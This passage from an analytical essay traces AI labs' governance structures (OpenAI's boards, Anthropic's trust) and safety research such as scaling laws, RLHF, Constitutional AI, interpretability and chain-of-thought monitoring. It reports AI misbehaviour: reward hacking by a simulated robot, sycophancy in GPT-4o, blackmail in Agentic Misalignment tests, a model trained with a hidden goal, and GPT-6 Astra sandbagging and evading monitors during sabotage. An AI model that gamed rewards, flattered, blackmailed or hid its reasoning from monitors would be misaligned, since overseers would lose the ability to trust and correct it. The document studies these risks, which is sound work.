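The new arm, OpenAI LP, could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors elected none of the directors, and existing directors chose new ones. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. For the first group, the limit was 100 times their investment:

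*investor's payout = the smaller of (share of profits) and (100 × investment)*

Anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $4 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $3 billion. If it came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

The cap could also make investors more cautious, though only in a company that was already doing extremely well. Suppose the same investor's share would be worth $1 billion if OpenAI delayed a system to make it safe. If OpenAI rushed, the share would have an even chance of being worth $10 billion or nothing. Without a cap, rushing is worth $5 billion on average, so the investor would prefer it. With the cap, the investor can't receive more than $1 billion, so rushing is worth $500 million on average and waiting is better. But if the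 share's possible values were a tenth as large, the cap wouldn't reduce the payout and the investor would still prefer to rush.

On paper, the capped-profit structure even let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety", as Altman put it in a draft message to Musk in October 2022. OpenAI's legal documents also warned investors that it would be wise to view their money in the spirit of a donation.

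### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details. Brockman resigned the same day.

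Legally, the structure worked as its designers intended. Four directors, none of them appointed by an investor, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without needing the consent of Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman then returned, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).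 Sutskever also left the board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed.

The directors could have held out, but most of the staff might then have rebuilt their work at Microsoft, which had ordinary shareholders and no profit cap. Sutskever was among the staff who threatened to leave, and their ability to do so decided the outcome. This makes Musk's 2017 remark look better than Sutskever's answer to it.

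It is less clear whether Altman's firing tested the board's power to stop something dangerous. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In May, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them have no good way to judge whether a system is safe, even if they aren't quarrelling over a particular system.

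### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. Investors wanted a change of this kind, and those who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. Former employees objected to the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, questioned it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October.

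The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. OpenAI has since sold more shares, which will have changed these figures. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can remove any of them. Its safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model, and the Group's directors may not consider shareholders' profits when deciding questions of safety. The main weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

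OpenAI also abolished the profit cap. This leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes a normal, very successful company, but worse off if it builds AGI, the technology that was the reason for the cap. As a simplified, invented example, suppose the caps had limited everyone else's payouts to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI made $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old system, whereas a 26% stake would bring it $208 billion. If AGI made $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $19 trillion before, compared with $5.2 trillion now. It would also have some extra shares, which it can claim if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

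The Foundation's powers over safety are more precise than anything in the 2019 structure. But they don't prevent staff from forcing the board to reverse a decision, as happened after the old board used its clear authority to dismiss Altman.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping. His legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, he asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

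Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he could not have control. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Brockman disclosed at the trial that his own stake was worth about $30 billion.

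On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its finding.

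### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, calls the company's structure "novel". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

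The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. To sue a listed company's directors, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Most of the people the mission is supposed to protect therefore can't enforce it. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

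The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the more unusual part of Anthropic's structure. It has room for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and they choose new members by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust owns a single special share, which pays it nothing but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

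The trust can fill a majority of four board seats, but only three of them as it likes. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the fourth also needs approval from the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that someone controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and Dario's sister, to serve on the committee and help decide on the trust's fourth director.

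The trust's directors lose their majority if that fourth seat is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops worked out who sat on the board in early October. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. This left three directors elected by the trust and three others, the two Amodeis and a representative of investors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie in most cases. So for about five months the trust did not fully use its right to choose most of the board, and he could have had the deciding vote. There is no sign that the two sides ever split in this way.

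Anthropic went public on November 19 that year. Just before the offering, it issued a special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. People who bought ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9% with other voting shareholders. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares generally carry no votes.

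Public investors have very little power over Anthropic, and the more realistic threat to the trust comes from inside the company. All seven founders can dissolve it if a majority of voting shareholders agrees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, for example, the founders and employees could join forces against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and adds that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

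Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust, since any one of them could save it by refusing. But this protection depends on the founders, and the trust would be most useful if they were the ones making the mistake. The trust's influence should grow with time. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to replace the directors quickly.

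### Capital and staff

| Structure | Who chooses its members | Whom it can remove | What it can block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's oversight board, 2014 | Google and DeepMind | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing, as far as is known | One meeting led nowhere |
| Project Mario (never adopted) | Planned split: three DeepMind, three Alphabet, three independent | Never settled | Whatever five of nine opposed | Google ended the talks |
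| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2019–2025 | Existing directors | The chief executive | Releases and payouts to investors | It dismissed Altman, who returned within five days |
| OpenAI Foundation, since 2025 | Existing directors | Any director of OpenAI Group | The release of a model | Musk's attempt to undo the for-profit structure failed because he sued too late |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | The directors it elects | Nothing directly; it acts through directors | It left one of its four seats empty for months |

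Google owned DeepMind outright and could refuse any limits on its control. OpenAI's investors got much of what they wanted without having votes. Microsoft had no board seat in 2023, but it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Investors in 2024 could attach conditions to their money, and a year later the profit cap was gone. Denying shareholders votes does little to limit their influence if the company will need more money from them the next year.

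Anthropic's suppliers have a similar kind of influence. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. That year's commitments would therefore exceed its annual revenue, even before salaries. Anthropic also had $131 billion in hand in October and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could afford to delay a model for several months. If the trust wanted to stop for several years, however, Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights beyond those their shares give them, but there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

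The employees' position is harder to predict. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023, when his return also protected the value of their shares. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, an average of nearly $44 million each if the figure excludes the founders. A trustee who wanted to hold back a model would be asking them to accept a loss on those shares, and could expect them to resist if they did not believe in the danger.

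But staff have also left companies because they thought their leaders were too reckless, as Anthropic's founders did. Former employees were among those who fought to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit. Anthropic's staff may take the danger more seriously than OpenAI's did, and their wealth could make them more independent as well as more attached to the share price. NPR reports that non-founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Someone with an average holding would get more than $4 million, enough that most people could afford to resign on principle.

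## What the belief changed in the research itself

A board may refuse to release a system a few times in a company's life, but researchers decide every week what to work on. Founders who were afraid of AI could influence those decisions without a board vote. Even when believers did a piece of research, their belief may not have caused it, since companies unconcerned about human extinction might have done the same work for profit. Some research that began as a precaution also made AI systems more capable.

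### Scale

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He wrote that big computer clusters were well worth getting but mattered less than the people who had the ideas. He had nearly reversed this view by 12 June 2017, when he wrote in an update that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI later published the update along with other emails.

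A large cluster had once let a company run many experiments at the same time but not make a single experiment much faster, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. By 2017 engineers could combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown 10 to 100 times. OpenAI was teaching a system to play the video game Dota 2, and even the simplified one-against-one version used more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, within one or two months.

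On 12 July he turned this into a general theory. He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers find it hard to keep track of an experiment that lasts much longer than a week. In his view, hardware speed therefore limited what anyone could discover. He compared computers to particle accelerators, because physicists with too small a machine cannot find out how the universe works, however clever they are. He admitted that several key ideas were still missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

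OpenAI had 600 GPUs at the time, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

His belief that AGI might be only four years away made this spending look reasonable, because savings would be of little use on that timeline and whoever came second might have no say in what followed. If AGI were forty years away, a small charity would be foolish to spend its donations on chips that would soon be obsolete. Sutskever wrote that with enough money OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million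 from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the billions its founders wanted.

Many of Sutskever's predictions were wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he expected OpenAI to work out by the end of August 2017 how to stop slightly altered images from fooling AI systems. His $10 billion figure was also far too low. Anthropic alone has since committed about ninety times as much, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. But he was right that much larger experiments would produce much better systems.

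In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave this idea a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and measured each model's loss. The loss is lower when the model has given a higher probability to the word that actually came next. As long as the size of the model and the amount of text grew in proportion to the compute, the loss followed a power law:

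*L* = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.05</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute used in training and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant that the researchers estimated from their results. In a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute.

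An 11% improvement in loss is larger than it sounds. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. If the loss falls from 3 to 2.67, perplexity falls from about 20 to 14.5. The regularity mattered even more to anyone raising money, because a company could estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. But the formula does not predict which abilities, useful or dangerous, the larger model will have. A few months after the scaling paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Four of the ten people who wrote the paper, including Dario Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic.

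Companies would almost certainly have built larger models for commercial reasons anyway. Sutskever's examples of the new scale came from Google and Facebook, and researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published similar power laws in December 2017 without any apparent concern about extinction. The belief probably affected the timing more, since it gave OpenAI a reason to bet heavily on scale before it had anything to sell. Of all the research choices in this history, the bet on scale did the most to make systems more capable and is the hardest to justify as a safety measure.

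### Learning from human preferences

In June 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about future machines into problems that researchers could study on existing ones. Their main example was a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may shut off its vision, and one rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. The paper also covered how to train a system when people have time to check only a little of its work. Amodei and his coauthors thought researchers could discuss such accidents usefully without mentioning superintelligence, which made the subject easier to accept for colleagues who found talk of extinction embarrassing.

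Designers make mistakes like these because they can't write down everything they want. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people could show a system what they wanted by comparing examples. Amodei of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind were both co-authors, although OpenAI's founders had set it up to compete with DeepMind. The method works as follows:

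1. The system attempts a task, and a person watches two short clips of what it did.
2. The person chooses the better clip, without having to explain why or be able to do the task.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. The system practises by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, which can judge far more attempts than a person could.
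5. People compare some of the new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model's scores have to predict people's choices. If it gives clip A a score of *r*<sub>A</sub> and clip B a score of *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub></sup>)

With scores of 1 and 0, this is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 6 and 5 also give about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the reward model to narrow or reverse the gap.

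In one test, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons made by a person in less than an hour. Another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, and a system much cleverer than its judges might find many more ways to look good. The method's inventors knew that it was therefore at most a partial answer to the fear of losing control.

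### From a safety method to ChatGPT

GPT-3 could write fluently, but it continued the text it was given instead of following the instructions in it. When someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. In early 2022 Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the preference method to this problem. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, used it to train GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT.

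People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, a technique from safety research improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way and released it in November 2022. The public could now use a language model without learning special ways to word requests, and ChatGPT's success set off a commercial race.

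Some company would probably have made a useful chatbot within a few years even if nobody had feared AI. Customers prefer software that follows instructions, and in January 2022 Google researchers described LaMDA, a conversational model they had improved with human ratings. But the people who developed the method at OpenAI did so partly for safety, and it helped make OpenAI's model the first to become a mass product.

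In a 2023 essay defending the work, Christiano argued that avoiding the technique would at best have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by faster and more abrupt change once they discovered their mistake. He was defending his own research, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. His argument is also weaker if people would have used the delay to prepare.

The weakness seen with the simulated hand has persisted in commercial systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreement.

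### Written principles

A reward model also hides the values it has learned. Someone who wants to know why it prefers one answer to another can look at thousands of contractors' choices, but those choices do not amount to a rule that anyone can read. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, which trains a model with a written list of principles:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the improved answers.
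2. The model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices take the place of people's judgements about harm when the developers fit the reward model.

People still judged how helpful the answers were. The researchers wanted to learn how AI could help supervise AI, because they expected human judgement to be inadequate for overseeing systems more capable than people. The method also had commercial advantages. AI judgements cost much less than contractors' judgements, and the resulting model was a better assistant because it explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

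Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, with principles adapted from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A much longer version, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and to put this above even its other ethical judgements if they conflict. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. The instruction responds directly to the fear of hidden goals, and a company worried only about sales would have had little reason to include it.

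Much of the rest would have been useful to any company that sells an assistant to millions of people. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its own rules for how its models should behave. Written principles let outsiders see and object to a developer's aims, but they don't prove that the model has adopted those aims. In the 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Anthropic's own models were among those that sometimes resorted to blackmail.

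### Looking inside the network

Two goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so developers may have to look inside a system to find out which one it has learned. Interpretability is the study of how a network's numbers produce its answers. Amodei had called transparency the linchpin of his debate with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Olah brought years of work on the subject to Anthropic.

In May 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that they had found millions of patterns inside one of their models, many of which matched recognisable ideas. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation, which showed that the pattern affected what the model did.

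In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This error doesn't imply deception, but it is a good reason not to rely on a system's account of itself.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested more directly whether investigators could find a hidden goal. They secretly trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment supports giving investigators this kind of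 access, but it can't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also found important clues in the training data. A deliberately planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Progress remains limited. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the questions it tried. That March, DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on a popular method for finding patterns, after simpler methods proved better at spotting harmful requests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says the science of reading a model's internal thoughts was still in its infancy in 2026.

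Fear of AI did more to create this research than to create chatbots, because for years there was little money in the research, though that is starting to change. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A tool that finds a hidden goal could also find the fault that makes a model bad at programming, so successful interpretability research would probably make systems more capable too.

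### Reasoning that people can read

Companies found an easier way to look for bad intentions largely by accident. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in a frontier system, so it can do only a limited amount of work before producing the next word. From 2024, developers trained models to write intermediate results on a scratchpad, called the chain of thought, and read them back before answering. Astral Codex Ten describes this as purely an attempt to make models more capable, which happened to be very good for safety. The notes are mostly in ordinary language, so if a model writes that it intends to break into a website, a person or a second AI system can stop it.

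OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring these notes can be far more effective than watching only what a model does. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this advantage might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The group included researchers from competing companies, among them Legg, Evan Hubinger and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

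GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, made their warning look well founded. Its system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its reasoning, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* noted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

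OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which people instructed it to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The drop is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret when a model has become better at avoiding flags.

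One suspected cause was a money-saving design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explained that part of Astra sends its intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read, through the same block of layers several times without writing them down. Studies have found that such "looped" designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Companies have a second commercial reason to use them, because they may make it harder for competitors to copy a model by training on its written reasoning.

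Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Other critics were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals taking the technique further. Pachocki answered that OpenAI had limited use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

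A study he helped supervise, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), partly supports him. It measured how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing anything down, as were models with some architectural changes. Trial-and-error training, and training on text produced by other models, could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers concluded that models would become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent. If they are right, the lower loss that scaling reliably produces also weakens one of the main ways of checking what a model intends.

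They called both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their notes were no better at evading monitors. It also describes a possible remedy from OpenAI's earlier research, which is to use a smaller model that writes at length. Such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. A company could therefore keep its models' reasoning readable this way if customers would accept slower answers or higher prices.

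Training might also restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing reasoning that made their final answers easier to predict. They tested this on three models that researchers had deliberately given harder-to-monitor reasoning, and all three improved. The method does not penalise a model when a monitor catches it, as such a penalty could teach the model to hide its intentions better. The method might not work as well on a system like Astra.

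Altman and Brockman now want companies to consider monitorability when deciding how fast to proceed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, they proposed perplexity as the main measure for shared capability thresholds and said the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability. The statement explicitly expresses the belief that AI could end human control, but OpenAI still released Astra after finding that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

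### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control a superintelligence. The company said that such a system could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet had a way to control one. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Sutskever had called compute the limit on progress, so the promise was a good test of how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

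*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that share. The team's leaders asked for extra GPUs between quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused. Most of the sources said the shortage became worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, because he had been the only member with enough influence to argue for more. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

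Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The promise was also vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. A team receiving 1% to 2% got between a fifth and two-fifths of what it was due if the promise meant 5% a year, and at most a tenth if it meant 20% every year. The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the supply later increased tenfold, the entire 20% would have amounted to 2% of the new total, spread over four years.

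OpenAI disbanded the team that May, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its members to other research groups. The team had about 25 people, roughly 3% of OpenAI's staff the previous November. It had published at least one substantial result, an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as people would have to supervise a superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August, including John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

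OpenAI's safety reorganisation can be interpreted more favourably. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported the company's explanation that it had brought safety researchers into its wider research operation, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence over it. But moving staff does not prevent a company from giving them the compute it promised.

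In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. That version is much easier to meet, because training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could count towards it, even though OpenAI would need to do that anyway to sell the chatbot.

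The same difficulty affects any comparison between companies. In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If Anthropic counted all its work on Claude's constitution, it could report a large share for safety while improving its main product. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, and says this takes significant compute. This is real spending, but it goes towards supervising a model already on sale. A yearly figure for research on controlling systems more capable than those a company sells would be a better test and much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

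## Secrecy, staged release and promises to stop

A company that fears its own technology has to decide how much research to publish, which systems to release and when to stop building them. OpenAI's founders had to defend their publication plans less than a month after announcing the company.

### The emails about openness

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email to Musk, dated 2 January 2016, from a sender it does not name. The email was about interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-sourcing AI, which means publishing it for anyone to use and change. The sender warned that openness would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex essay from the previous month. In the essay's hypothetical example, a careful researcher, Dr. Good, would test a powerful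 AI before using it, while a careless one, Dr. Amoral, would switch it on at once. If both could download the same program, Dr. Amoral would have it running first.

Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted its argument if there was a "hard takeoff", a rise in AI ability too sudden for people to react to. He reasoned that if safe AI was also harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help unscrupulous people build unsafe AI if they had enough hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

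Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Researchers like to publish, and OpenAI was competing for them with companies that paid more, so it had a business reason for openness before it had one for secrecy.

In March a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying this was the best approach for now, but it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He promised that OpenAI would give away the benefits of its research either way. Musk approved the wording, so the founders were willing to tell the public about at least part of the plan.

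### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on this plan with a language model in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

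These dangers of misuse did not threaten human survival. But OpenAI called its decision "an experiment", and wanted AI researchers to start discussing what they should publish, before models became more dangerous. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

OpenAI and several universities studied the GPT-2 models between releases. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at an average of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the largest was only slightly more convincing than the one before it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had found "no strong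 evidence of misuse".

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Other critics thought the delay was pointless because someone would soon copy the model. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model. They estimated that the computing to train it cost $50,000.

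The lack of visible misuse could mean that caution worked or that the danger was small. The Brown version was freely available for more than two months before OpenAI released its own, also without obvious harm, which makes the second explanation more likely. The delay still gave OpenAI practice at holding back a model, and it did the company little harm. It lasted nine months and drew some ridicule, but OpenAI had no product to sell at the time.

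### Closed weights and the commercial explanation

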